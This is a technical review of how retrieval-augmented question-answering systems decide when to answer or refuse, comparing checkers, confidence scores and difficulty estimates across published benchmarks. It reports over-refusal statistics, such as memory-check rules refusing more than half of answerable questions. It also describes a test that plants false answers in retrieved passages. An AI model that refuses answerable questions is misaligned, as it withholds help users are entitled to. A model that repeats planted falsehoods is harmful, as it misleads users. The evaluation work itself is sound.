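GPT-4o-mini did better than embedding checks when Sinha asked it whether each answer was faithful. It wrongly flagged 7% of HaluEval's faithful answers, although it caught only 67% of the unfaithful ones. Sinha estimates that embedding checks would wrongly flag about 78% of faithful answers at the same catch rate. The GPT-4o-mini result comes from 200 examples, and missing a third of unsupported answers would be unacceptable for most medical or legal uses.

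Entailment scores can be informative even when they perform poorly at a strict catch rate, because that performance depends almost entirely on the few unfaithful answers that score highest. Suppose 90% of unfaithful answers score below every faithful one, and the other 10% score above every faithful one. The AUROC is 0.90, but catching 95% of the unfaithful answers requires flagging all the faithful ones.

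*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) compared detectors by AUROC, and its results depend heavily on the data. Sinha treats HaluEval's errors as real, but *RAGognizer* classes them as artificially induced, so the two results on that set may not predict how well detectors catch a system's ordinary mistakes. MiniCheck and LettuceDetect are models built to check text against a source.

| Checker | RAGTruth | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench |
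|---|---|---|---|---|
| General entailment model (DeBERTa-v3) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| LettuceDetect-L | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

LettuceDetect's developers trained it on other examples from RAGTruth, which probably explains the 0.92. An operator who chose it for that figure could find that it performs worse on their own documents.

The entailment check fails on multi-hop questions because no single passage entails the answer. In the *Parasite* example, neither of the two needed passages by itself entails "1969", so the formula above gives a low score to a fully supported answer.

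*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) tested checking passages one at a time. This worked well on SQuAD, where a single paragraph holds the answer, with an AUROC of up to 0.95. On the multi-hop set HotpotQA, the AUROC was about 0.28 lower. Scores there bunched so close to zero that a threshold of just 0.10 still rejected 84% of the passages that contained the answer. Lowering the threshold for hard questions can't fix such a score. The paper's remedy is to split the question into single steps and check each one. Giving the checker all the passages at once might also work.

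### Judging whether the passages suffice

A sufficiency judgement needs the question and the passages but no draft answer. Joren and colleagues defined context as sufficient when the passages support some plausible answer, and asked a language model to label each case by that definition. The definition covers some cases that a similarity score would miss. If the question is "What country does Ali live in?" and the passage says only that Ali lives in Paris, the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

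Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. An entailment model scored 83%, even though, unlike Gemini, it was given the right answer.

Refusing whenever the label is "insufficient" would lose the correct answers that models give without enough evidence. Some of those come from memory and some from luck, as with yes/no questions, where a guess is right half the time. Joren and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the HotpotQA questions it answered by more than 5 points when it answered about 70% of them. For the smaller Gemma 27B on MuSiQue,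 the label's fitted weight was zero, and accuracy was no better than with confidence alone.

The case for refusing on the label alone is much stronger when the passages are the only permitted source, but the label still needs checking on multi-hop questions. To save computing, Joren and colleagues used a smaller rater for the regression, splitting long passages into chunks and calling the context sufficient if any one chunk was. If two needed facts are in different chunks, this procedure can wrongly label the context insufficient. Passage-by-passage entailment has the same problem.

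### Telling the model to refuse

The simplest sufficiency check is an instruction in the prompt to refuse when the passages don't contain the answer. It works well when the passages are plainly irrelevant. In *I Don't Know* (2026), a small study with 30 questions, models given irrelevant passages refused to answer in 234 of 240 runs. But when the passages were incomplete, a standard system built on a GPT model confidently answered 19 of the 30 questions.

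Thakur and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting on their *Minecraft* questions, letting the model decide whether to answer or refuse. With one search per question, the models attempted 97.3% of answerable questions on average and refused 56.4% of unanswerable ones. When they could search repeatedly, the refusal rate on unanswerable questions fell to 46.4%, probably because more searching turns up more passages that look relevant. Among models that attempted at least 95% of answerable questions, the best, Gemma 4 31B, refused 83.3% of unanswerable ones, so some recent models answer unanswerable questions less often than others.

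In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models the same questions with different sets of five passages. One set was good, one mixed good passages with irrelevant ones, one did not contain the answer, and one was misleading. To make the misleading set, Setiawan replaced the right answer in one passage with a false one of the same type. For a question about who sang a certain song, the edited passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

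When instructed to refuse if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the answer was missing. When a passage was misleading, they answered 41.6%, and most of those answers repeated the planted name. The table gives averages over the three models and two question sets. The last two columns cover only questions that a model had answered correctly from good passages under the plain instruction, so the plain-instruction row starts at zero.

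| Rule | Answered despite misleading passage | Refused with good passages | Refused with mixed passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of refusing | 58.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Plain instruction to refuse | 41.6% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Instruction to reason first, then decide | 37.8% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Refuse if the model's memory gives a different answer | 13.3% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Refuse if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

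The last two rules also asked the model for an answer without any passages. One compared this answer word by word with the answer the model gave with passages, and the other used an entailment model to look for contradictions. Both caught most of the misleading cases, but with mixed passages they refused more than half of the questions that the model could answer. Small models often remember facts wrongly, so a correct passage can conflict with what they remember. Retrieval is most useful for facts that a model doesn't know, so a check against memory tends to refuse the questions where passages help most.

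Models did better on harder questions in at least one respect. Across the five rules, they refused 81.7% of misleading cases on HotpotQA and 52.4% on Natural Questions, where most questions need only one fact. Setiawan suggests this is because a false name in a chain of facts tends to clash with the next link.

An answer that repeats a false name planted in a passage is wrong, but the passage does support it. The answer would therefore get a high score even from a perfect measure of support, or from a perfect sufficiency judge, because passages can be sufficient for a false answer. No threshold on support will fix this, so an operator worried about false documents has to vet the corpus or compare independent sources.

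### The model's own confidence

Confidence scores come from the model that writes the draft. The usual one is the average log-probability the model gave the words of its answer. Another, semantic entropy, measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. Confidence responds to the evidence to some degree. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones lowered both accuracy and certainty for most systems on two of three tasks. But in Ridder and colleagues' comparison, semantic entropy detected unsupported answers with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.74, depending on the dataset.

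*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) helps explain why confidence falls short. Wagner asked five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters questions from the SelfAware benchmark, with no passages to consult. Half the questions had no definite answer. Wagner then compared the models' confidence in right answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions.

Confidence was 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it was almost the same for wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. A classifier trained on confidence measures separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. A second classifier, trained on the model's internal activations at the end of the question, reached 0.97 to 0.99, but its score barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

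With two such scores, the system can be set to answer only if both clear their own thresholds. A simplified example shows the advantage. Suppose confidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and its mean is 1 for right answers and 0 for the other two groups. Suppose also that 95% of answerable questions and 10% of unanswerable ones clear the second score's threshold, independently of confidence.

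| Rule | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 1.64 | 26% | 5% | 5% |
| Confidence above 0.84, and second score passes | 53% | 19% | 2% |
| Confidence above 0, and second score passes | 80% | 48% | 5% |

A confidence threshold strict enough to screen out unanswerable questions on its own also withholds most right answers. When the second score is used to screen out those questions, the confidence threshold can be lower. But a lower threshold lets through more wrong answers to answerable questions, which the second score doesn't stop. An operator who can't tolerate those errors will gain less than the bottom row suggests.

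Wagner allowed the system to answer up to 15% of unanswerable questions and to release up to 50% of wrong drafts, which is a generous limit. Within those limits, Llama-3.1-8B gave 75% of right answers with the pair of thresholds, compared with 31% with confidence alone. Those percentages come from 16 test questions, so the difference is 12 answers against 5. Combining both scores into one number with a single threshold gave 13. Using two scores was clearly better than using one here, but the gain did not come from having separate thresholds. Separate thresholds do let an operator set and report a limit for each kind of error.

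Wagner also points out that the answerable and unanswerable questions in SelfAware, the first benchmark, come from different sources and cover different subjects. A bag-of-words classifier, which only counts the words in the question, told them apart with an AUROC of 0.87, so much of the second score's apparent success may be topic recognition.

A fairer test used CREPE, a set of real questions from a web forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. On these questions, the word-counting classifier's score fell to 0.59, and the classifier trained on internal activations fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. Classifiers trained on confidence stayed at 0.50 to 0.58, and asking the models directly whether the question contained a mistake scored at most 0.67.

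A prompt couldn't make up for the missing information. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it flagged 74% of the questions that contained one, but also 57% of those that didn't. When the activation score determined which questions got that instruction, the rates fell to 42% and 14%, so a flag was much more likely to be correct.

Wagner's second score won't transfer directly to retrieval. "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" is a perfectly good question, and you can't tell from its wording that the search missed the passage with the birth year. The second score therefore has to depend on the retrieved passages. A sufficiency judgement is the natural candidate, and Joren and colleagues' regression already combines one with confidence.

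### What a score needs before the threshold varies

Varying the threshold can't make up for information that the score lacks. To check whether the score lacks information, the operator can take labelled examples of each question type and plot the share of drafts at each score that are both supported and correct.

If the line for hard questions is nearly flat, as it would be for top similarity on logical questions, those questions need a different score. If the lines for easy and hard questions both rise but one sits higher than the other, a varying threshold or a corrected score should help. If the lines coincide, the score itself is no reason to vary the threshold.

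The difference between the lines also has to be large enough to measure. With 100 labelled hard questions that score close to 0.8 and succeed about 80% of the time, the measured success rate is uncertain by about plus or minus 8 percentage points. A real difference of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, and a threshold tuned to it might make decisions worse. The difference should also appear on documents not used for tuning, given how poorly the repository thresholds and LettuceDetect's ranking carried over.

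It makes sense to improve the score before dividing questions into types. Some of what looks like a difficulty effect comes from checking passages one at a time, or from using confidence in place of a sufficiency judgement. Fixing either problem may reduce the differences between question types, and any thresholds tuned on the old score would need retuning anyway.

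## Estimating specificity, ambiguity and domain complexity

Varying the threshold with difficulty requires estimating how hard each question is without knowing the right answer. The usual candidates for this estimate are how specific the question is, how ambiguous it is and how complex its domain is. A system can estimate these from the wording alone, from the wording and the search results, or after drafting an answer. Using the wording alone takes almost no computation, but the evidence that such estimates predict failure is weak.

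### Specificity

A specific question narrows down what would count as an answer. The standard measure is how rare its words are in the corpus. The inverse document frequency (IDF) of a term *t* is

IDF(*t*) = log(*N* / *N*ₜ)

where *N* is the number of documents and *N*ₜ the number that contain the term. As *Deep Reinforced Query Reformulation for Information Retrieval* (2020) explains, averaging over the terms gives a figure for the whole question. The table does this for three questions, using invented counts for a corpus of a million passages, logarithms to base 10, and no common words such as "when".

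| Question | IDF of each term | Average |
|---|---|---|
| When was *Parasite*'s director born? | parasite 3.0, director 1.3, born 1.0 | 1.8 |
| When was Bong Joon-ho born? | Bong 3.7, Joon-ho 4.0, born 1.0 | 2.9 |
| What is Bong Joon-ho's shoe size? | Bong 3.7, Joon-ho 4.0, shoe 3.0, size 1.3 | 3.0 |

Naming the director raises the average from 1.8 to 2.9 and makes the question easier, because the search now needs one passage instead of two. But the question about shoe size has the highest average, even though the corpus probably doesn't contain the answer.

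Rare words in a specific question help the search find passages on the right subject, but the question needs more exact evidence, which fewer passages can supply. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example "Who won the most MVP awards in the NBA?" One passage labelled relevant mentions winning "the award a record six times" but leaves out the player's name. The model they tested correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar" from memory but answered incorrectly when given the passage.

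Average IDF is a poor predictor of how much retrieval will improve an answer. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) correlated the two on 3,600 questions from each of three datasets, using two models with 8 and 10 billion parameters. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.14, so IDF explained at most 2% of the variation in improvement.

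The type of search also matters. Veselý (2026), in *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification*, notes that keyword search handles rare terms well and paraphrases poorly, while dense search does the opposite. In Dado and colleagues' results, the correlation with IDF reached 0.14 for keyword search but never exceeded 0.05 for dense search. An operator who switches from keyword to dense search could lose this already weak signal.

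Using the passages helps much more. A small model that Dado and colleagues trained on the question and the top five passages had correlations of 0.12 to 0.50. A second model, which also compared drafts written with and without the passages, reached 0.45 to 0.89, but it needs two drafts per question.

These figures don't directly measure failure, because retrieval improves nothing when the model already answers correctly without it. Tian and colleagues tried to predict answer quality itself on Natural Questions. Their five predictors based on search results had correlations with quality ranging from −0.13 to 0.30. Combining several kinds of predictor worked better than using any one of them.

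### Ambiguity

A question is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading and the readings have different answers. Sometimes a word with several meanings causes the ambiguity. *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions* (Samadi and Rafiei, 2023) gives the example "Who released the 2012 record of Red?", where "Red" is an album title but also a common word for a colour.

In other cases the question omits something about the user. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a legal question-answering system, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The system finds the right clause, which says that employees qualify after two years of continuous service, and answers yes, but the user has worked there for only fourteen months. A support score could be high here because the passage supports the general rule, so a stricter threshold might not prevent the mistake.

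*Combining Query Performance Predictors* (2025) describes one way to measure a query term's ambiguity, which is to average the similarity between every pair of documents in the corpus that contain the term. Documents that mention "red" cover paint, wine and traffic lights, so their average similarity is low. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, but a sample of pairs is enough.

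Baidya instead looks at the wording, and averages five signals, each between 0 and 1:

- the question has four words or fewer
- it has a pronoun that refers to nothing in the question
- it has a vague quantifier, such as "some"
- it names no person, place or other entity
- it makes a comparison without giving both sides.

If each signal is 0 or 1, "Is it better?" scores 0.8, because only the vague quantifier is absent. "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" scores 0.2, the same as "Who directed *Parasite*?", which is clear but short. The question about "Red" scores 0. Baidya's system prompts the user for clarification only above 0.45, which requires at least three signals, so it would miss the ambiguity in both the redundancy pay and "Red" questions. These signals detect incomplete wording, which is only one source of ambiguity.

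Baidya also defines a joint signal of whether the system should answer:

*A* = confidence × coverage × (1 − ambiguity) × (1 − conflict)

Here confidence is the score of the best-matching passage, and coverage is the share of the question's words that appear in the retrieved passages (not the share of questions answered). Conflict is one minus the average similarity between the retrieved passages. Because the factors are multiplied, one very bad factor brings the result close to zero.

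The product is hard to interpret at middling values, though. *A* is about 0.40 when confidence is 0.9, coverage 0.8, ambiguity 0.2 and conflict 0.3. It is also 0.40 when confidence is 0.4, coverage is 1, and ambiguity and conflict are both 0. An operator would want to treat these cases differently. The product also can't be read as a probability until someone calibrates it.

Baidya didn't implement the product. The tested system instead checked separate cut-offs in order, starting with conflict, and also asked a language model whether the passages were sufficient. The test had 900 questions, split equally between those the system should have answered, clarified and refused. It made the right choice 38% of the time, compared with 34% for a standard system and 33% for guessing. It recognised 40% of the questions that needed clarification, but only 13% of those it should have refused. Its rate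 of hallucinated answers fell from 42.7% to 33.8%, while the share of questions it answered fell from 67.3% to 54.0%. Both fell by about a fifth, so the drop in hallucinations may come mostly from answering less often, not from better choices about which questions to answer.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model to make the choice worked better on single questions, with 78% accuracy, but accuracy was only 26% in conversations. Baidya attributes this to an input limit that cut off the earlier turns, so the model saw questions like "Did she win any awards for that performance?" without being able to tell who "she" was.

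#### Generating several readings

A more expensive approach is to have a language model write out several readings of the question, then search and answer under each one. If *H* is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how much they vary, then

ambiguity = *H*(answers overall) − average *H*(answers within one reading).

Suppose someone asks a system that answers from an employee handbook, "What is the notice period?" The question could mean notice from the employee or from the employer, and the two readings are equally likely. If the system always answers "one month" for one reading and "three months" for the other, the overall entropy is 1 bit and the entropy within each reading is 0, so the ambiguity is 1 bit. If both readings lead to "one month", the ambiguity is 0 and the system doesn't need to ask which was meant. The ambiguity is also 0 if the system gives each answer half the time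 under both readings, because the uncertainty then comes from the evidence and a clearer question would not remove it.

Counting pronouns and short questions can't make these distinctions because it ignores the answers. But generating readings requires a search and several drafts for each reading, and it works only if the model thinks of the reading the user intended. For the redundancy question, the model would also have to think of facts the user left out. Using the wording signals to decide when to generate readings would save money, but it would skip the redundancy question.

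#### Ambiguity and conflict

Sources can conflict even when the question is clear. If one passage gives Bong's birth year as 1969 and another gives 1970, rewording the question will not resolve the conflict. A system should ask the user for help only when the passages conflict because they concern different people called Bong, since a fuller name would show which one the user means.

Baidya's conflict measure cannot separate the two, because it measures whether passages differ in subject, not whether they contradict each other. Passages giving 1969 and 1970 as the birth year would have nearly identical embeddings, so their conflict score would be close to 0. The *Parasite* question needs one passage on the film and another on its director's birth, and these could have a much higher conflict score although they agree. The measure may therefore penalise multi-hop questions for needing varied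 evidence. An entailment model that checks passages for contradictions would be better.

### Domain complexity

Domain complexity covers the number of reasoning steps a question requires, the rarity of the people and things it mentions, and the amount of specialist vocabulary it uses.

**Reasoning steps.** Samadi and Rafiei distinguish two kinds of multi-hop question. In a bridge question, one document supplies what the search needs to find the next, as when the system must identify the director before looking up a birth year. A comparison question names both subjects, for example "Were Stanley Kubrick and Elio Petri from different countries?" If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two documents that question *q* needs, the chance of finding both is

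- bridge: P(*c*₁ | *q*) × P(*c*₂ | *q*, *c*₁)
- comparison: P(*c*₁ | *q*) × P(*c*₂ | *q*).

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, every step succeeds for 81% of two-step questions and 66% of four-step questions. Samadi and Rafiei estimate the probabilities from the question and corpus statistics, and report that the resulting estimate predicts multi-hop performance better than measures designed for single searches.

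Counting the steps is harder than it looks from the formula. In HotpotQA's training set, about 20% of questions fitted the bridge pattern, 14% fitted the comparison pattern, and 63% fitted both. Some questions needed only one document. For example, a single article fully answers the question of who used the stage name Aladin and worked as a consultant.

**Rare entities.** Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, computed 27 features of questions and their context, including each entity's Wikipedia page views, the number of facts about it in Wikidata, and the frequency of the rarest phrase in the question. They used these features to decide whether an 8-billion-parameter model should search or answer from memory.

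On 500 questions from Natural Questions, always searching got 49.6% right, and using page views to decide when to search got 49.8%, a difference of one question. Perfect decisions about when to search would have got 60.8%. Adding measures of the model's uncertainty to the other features didn't help either, and Marina and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of feature mostly substitute for each other. Rare entities may still make questions harder, but page views were too crude a measure for predicting which questions would benefit from a search.

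**Specialist vocabulary.** Veselý, whose project concerned Czech nuclear regulations, gives several reasons why dense search misses passages that are in the corpus, including technical terms that the embedding model did not see in training. A simple measure of specialist vocabulary would be the share of a question's words that are much more common in the corpus than in general text. Veselý used cruder features that work in any language, such as average word length and whether the question contains digits. Combined with 19 features based on search scores, they predicted search success with an AUROC of 0.856 on a benchmark of 14,514 questions about page images, compared with 0.835 for a set of older predictors. This small gain came from all the features together, so it doesn't show that vocabulary was responsible.

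#### Trained complexity classifiers

An operator can also train a classifier on examples instead of combining such features by hand. In *Adaptive-RAG*, an influential early attempt, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to sort questions into those a model could answer from memory, those that needed one search and those that needed several. They labelled each training question by the simplest strategy that produced the right answer. Complexity therefore depended on the system, and a question that a large model could answer from memory might require a search by a small one.

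When all three strategies failed on a question, Jeong and colleagues labelled it by its dataset, assigning one search to questions from single-hop sets and several to questions from multi-hop sets. That makes sense for choosing a strategy, but it leaves the classifier with no category for questions on which every strategy fails, which are the ones a refusal rule most needs to identify.

The classifier, with 770 million parameters, chose the right category 54.5% of the time. It recognised only 31% of the questions that the model could answer from memory, and sent most of the rest to a single search. A version with 60 million parameters was nearly as accurate, at 53.5%. Even so, with one 3-billion-parameter model, choosing a strategy for each question took fewer than half as many steps as always searching repeatedly, and answer quality was only slightly lower.

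*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina et al.) later compared 35 methods, including Adaptive-RAG, on 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows the AUROC of three of these methods in predicting whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer correctly from memory. Mean entropy is the model's average uncertainty over the words of its answer, and SeaKR measures how consistent the model's internal activations are.

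| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Mean entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Adaptive-RAG was close to chance on the first three datasets, which are single-hop. It did better on the multi-hop sets, perhaps because a question's wording often shows that it needs several steps but rarely shows whether the model knows a particular fact. SeaKR was the best of the three methods on single-hop questions, but its ranking was worse than chance on 2Wiki, and mean entropy was the most consistent across the datasets.

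None of this establishes which method best predicts failure in retrieval-grounded answering, because the methods were predicting what the model could answer from memory. A model can't answer a question about last week's news from memory, but it may answer easily when given the right passage.

### The Retrieval Confidence Score

*Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* uses a Retrieval Confidence Score to estimate the probability that the top five passages include every passage the question requires, a target closer to what a refusal rule needs. The score doesn't predict whether the model will then answer correctly.

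The score combines up to nine features. Five come from the similarity scores of a first search: the top score, its gap to the next, the mean of the top three, the entropy of the scores, and the ratio of the top score to the mean of the top 50. Three come from a second search that uses clues from the first: its top score, the gap to the next and the entropy. The ninth is the number of words in the question. A logistic model turns them into a probability:

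*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁φ₁ + … + *w*₉φ₉ + *b*)))

where the φs are the features, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from labelled questions. On MuSiQue, the model learned from 486 questions. Among the half of the 514 test questions with the highest scores, the search missed a needed passage 20.6% of the time, compared with 39.5% overall.

The study removed features one at a time to see which ones mattered. It measured performance as the success rate among answered questions, averaged over coverage levels from 0 to 100%. The full model scored 0.790 on MuSiQue and 0.873 on HoVer, a set of claims that a system must verify from several passages.

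| Feature removed | Change on MuSiQue | Change on HoVer |
|---|---|---|
| Question length | −0.012 | −0.002 |
| Mean of the top three scores | −0.001 | −0.026 |
| Top score relative to the mean of the top 50 | −0.003 | −0.015 |
| Top score | 0.000 | −0.015 |

Question length mattered most on MuSiQue and hardly at all on HoVer, where the mean of the top three scores mattered most. Removing any one feature changed the results only slightly, partly because the remaining features carry some of the same information.

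The two tests also used different search systems. On MuSiQue, a language model helped choose the passages from two rounds of search, while HoVer used a single dense search. The search system alone can change how useful a feature is. On MuSiQue, ranking questions from shortest to longest scored 0.175 above random with the language model, but only 0.060 above random with dense search alone. An operator who changes the search system should therefore refit the model, even if the questions stay the same.

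Longer questions can be easier or harder to answer. *Deep Reinforced Query Reformulation for Information Retrieval* describes the older assumption that longer queries are better specified and so easier to search for. Baidya's signals likewise count very short questions as a warning sign. On MuSiQue, however, longer questions tended to have more steps and fail more often. Both may be true, because "Is it better?" is too short to answer, while the search can fail on any clause of a question with four nested clauses. A logistic model with one weight for length can't represent both effects, so an operator who receives both kinds of question might use separate features for very short and very long ones.

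A model trained on MuSiQue scored 0.942 on 2Wiki, almost as high as the 0.947 of a model trained on 2Wiki itself. This is limited evidence of transfer, because random scores achieve 0.841 on 2Wiki, where most searches succeed, and question length alone reaches 0.947. The model may have learned little more from MuSiQue than that long questions are harder. Both datasets also draw on Wikipedia, and the test used the same search system for each.

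This measure also depends only on how the model ranks questions. Searches succeeded 60.5% of the time on MuSiQue and 85.5% on 2Wiki, so the probabilities could be too low after the transfer even if the ranking is good. If the overall success rate were the only difference, a 2Wiki question with a score of 0.60 would have about an 85% chance of success, but a system with a threshold of 0.8 would refuse it.

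### Three faults to check for

A difficulty estimate calculated only from the support score *s* adds no information. Suppose an operator defines difficulty as 1 − *s* and raises the threshold with it, so that τ = 0.5 + 0.4(1 − *s*). The system then answers when *s* ≥ 0.5 + 0.4(1 − *s*), which is equivalent to using a fixed threshold of about 0.64.

The overlap is usually partial. Eight of the nine features in the Retrieval Confidence Score come from search scores, so it would add less for an operator whose support score is the top similarity than for one who uses a sufficiency judgement. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* proves that its features can beat random refusal only if they carry information about success. A difficulty estimate must also carry information that the support score lacks. The earlier check for question types works here too. At the same support score, questions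 with higher estimated difficulty should fail more often.

A question that looks easy to a person may still be hard for the search system. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) reports that search models trained on relevance labels are biased towards documents resembling those that annotators tend to mark as relevant. Other documents were harder to find, even when compared with closely matched ones, though the gap was considerably smaller for keyword search. In a company's corpus, the harder-to-find documents might be tables or terse maintenance logs, and nothing in the question would show that its answer is in one of them.

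A question can also be harder for a person than for the system. A person might need to look up both Kubrick and Petri to compare their nationalities, but the question already contains both names to search for. People's ratings of difficulty are therefore poor training labels. Running the system on questions with known answers and recording where it fails gives better ones, as Jeong and colleagues did for the questions that at least one strategy got right.

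Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained classifiers on uncertainty measures from one dataset and tested them on the others. The accuracy of the final answers usually changed by less than 4%. The classifiers' ability to predict which questions the model could answer without searching often held up too, but it fell sharply for some pairs of datasets and never improved. Stable answer accuracy can hide this loss, because the classifiers tended to trigger more searches on unfamiliar questions. If they decided when to refuse instead of when to search, the same excess caution would cause false refusals.

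Benchmark results may also be a poor guide to real use. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested six uncertainty methods on 1,659 questions that users had asked a commercial system from MTS AI. The AUROC for predicting which questions the model could answer from its own knowledge ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Mean entropy was again the best, but the measure based on the similarity of repeated answers fell to 0.52, from 0.74 on TriviaQA.

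## Turning the estimates into a threshold for each question

An operator with a support score *s* and estimates of specificity, ambiguity and complexity still has to combine them into a decision. The three usual ways are to write a formula for the threshold by hand, to set one threshold for each type of question, or to train a model on the score and the estimates and apply a single threshold to its output.

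A threshold that varies by question is equivalent to an adjusted score with a single cut at zero, because "answer if *s* ≥ τ(*q*)" is the same rule as "answer if *s* − τ(*q*) ≥ 0". Conversely, if a trained model's output rises with *s*, a single cut on that output gives each question a threshold, which is the lowest *s* at which the system answers. For example, a single cut on the output of Joren and colleagues' regression amounts to two thresholds on the model's confidence, one for passages labelled sufficient and one for the rest.

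A formula for the threshold needs no labelled data, and anyone can read it. Setting a threshold for each question type requires labelled data, but it lets an operator promise a separate error rate for each type. A trained model also needs labelled data, but it can learn how much weight to give each estimate.

Since *s* − τ(*q*) is itself a score, an operator can compute its AUROC on labelled questions and compare it with the AUROC of *s* alone. If it is no higher, varying the threshold probably isn't helping to separate right drafts from wrong ones.

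### A formula written by hand

The weights in this formula are invented for illustration:

τ = 0.60 + 0.15 × ambiguity + 0.15 × complexity − 0.10 × specificity

The table applies it to three questions that all have a support score of 0.62.

| Question | Specificity | Ambiguity | Complexity | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was Bong Joon-ho born? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.555 | Answer |
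| When was the director of the first Korean film to win Best Picture born? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.66 | Refuse |
| What did the director say about it? | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.775 | Refuse |

Refusing the vague question seems reasonable. But suppose that for the Best Picture question, the search returns a passage saying that Bong Joon-ho, born in 1969, directed *Parasite*, the first Korean film to win the award. That passage settles the question, so if the draft answer is "1969", the refusal is false. The complexity estimate came from the question's wording, which suggests that several searches are needed, and the formula doesn't lower the estimate when one passage is enough.

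The formula may count difficulty twice, because difficulty may already have lowered the support score before the formula raises the threshold. Suppose the checker scores long questions lower, so equally good evidence gets 0.70 on the simple question but 0.62 on the complex Best Picture question. The simple question then clears its threshold by 0.145, while the complex one misses by 0.04. The lower score accounts for 0.08 of the 0.185 gap between these margins, and the higher threshold accounts for the other 0.105. Without the increase for complexity, the system would have answered both questions.

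If the score is calibrated for each type of question, the drop in the score already fully corrects for complexity, so the weight on complexity should be zero. A positive weight makes sense only if complex questions fail more often than simple ones at the same score. The right weight can also be negative. For example, checking passages one at a time gives very low scores to multi-hop questions that have good evidence, so those questions may need a lower threshold.

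Errors in the complexity estimate can cause false refusals. For example, a question might score 0.62 when its threshold should be 0.60. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold rises above 0.62 about a third of the time, and the system refuses a question it should answer. Giving the complexity estimate less weight in the threshold reduces this problem. When the errors have the same variance as complexity itself, the best weight is about half what it would be with perfect estimates.

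A weight of 0.15 is arbitrary unless it is chosen to suit the distribution of the score. If the score is a similarity that usually lies between 0.75 and 0.85, a shift of 0.15 can outweigh it completely. If the score is an entailment probability that is nearly always below 0.05 or above 0.95, the same shift changes almost no decisions.

Adding terms also lets a high score on one hide a low score on another. Singh (2026), in *TechRAG*, avoids this in a hand-written score for a system that answers questions from papers on tires and vehicle dynamics. Retrieval confidence contributes up to 40 points. Specific data in the passages, the number of sources, complete metadata and recency contribute up to 60 in total. Before adding this second group of points, the system multiplies it by the retrieval score divided by 25, with the multiplier kept between 0.2 and 1. Passages with 10 points for retrieval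 and 50 for the rest therefore get 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 30 points instead of 60. Singh uses fixed cutoffs of 50 and 80 to decide how much to search elsewhere, not when to refuse. The same multiplication would work in a refusal rule, where it would stop well-organised but irrelevant passages from clearing the threshold.

### VERIRAG's threshold for scientific claims

Mohole, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRAG*, published a formula for a varying threshold in a system that checks biomedical claims against retrieved papers. The system grades each paper on an 11-point checklist of research methods, then combines the supporting and refuting papers into a score between 0 and 1. The threshold for accepting a claim is

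τ = 0.5 × π + 0.5 × *f*(specificity, testability, required standard) + *C* × max(0, *N*/*N*₀ − 1)

where π is a preset probability for the standard of evidence that the claim requires, such as "robust study" or "settled science". The function *f* is a ridge regression, a linear formula fitted with a penalty that keeps its weights small. *N* is the number of papers available, *N*₀ the number at the start, and *C* a scaling constant. The system keeps the result between 0.5 and 0.95. With invented values of π = 0.8, *f* = 0.6 and *C* = 0.05, the threshold starts at 0.70 and rises to 0.75 when the number of papers doubles.

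The threshold rises with the amount of evidence because the score adds up the contributions of individual papers, so several weak supporting papers can produce a high score. A question-answering system that scores a draft by its best passage could have a similar problem, since retrieving 50 passages instead of 5 gives more chances for a misleading match. If the score is calibrated, however, raising the threshold this way would only cause false refusals on well-documented subjects.

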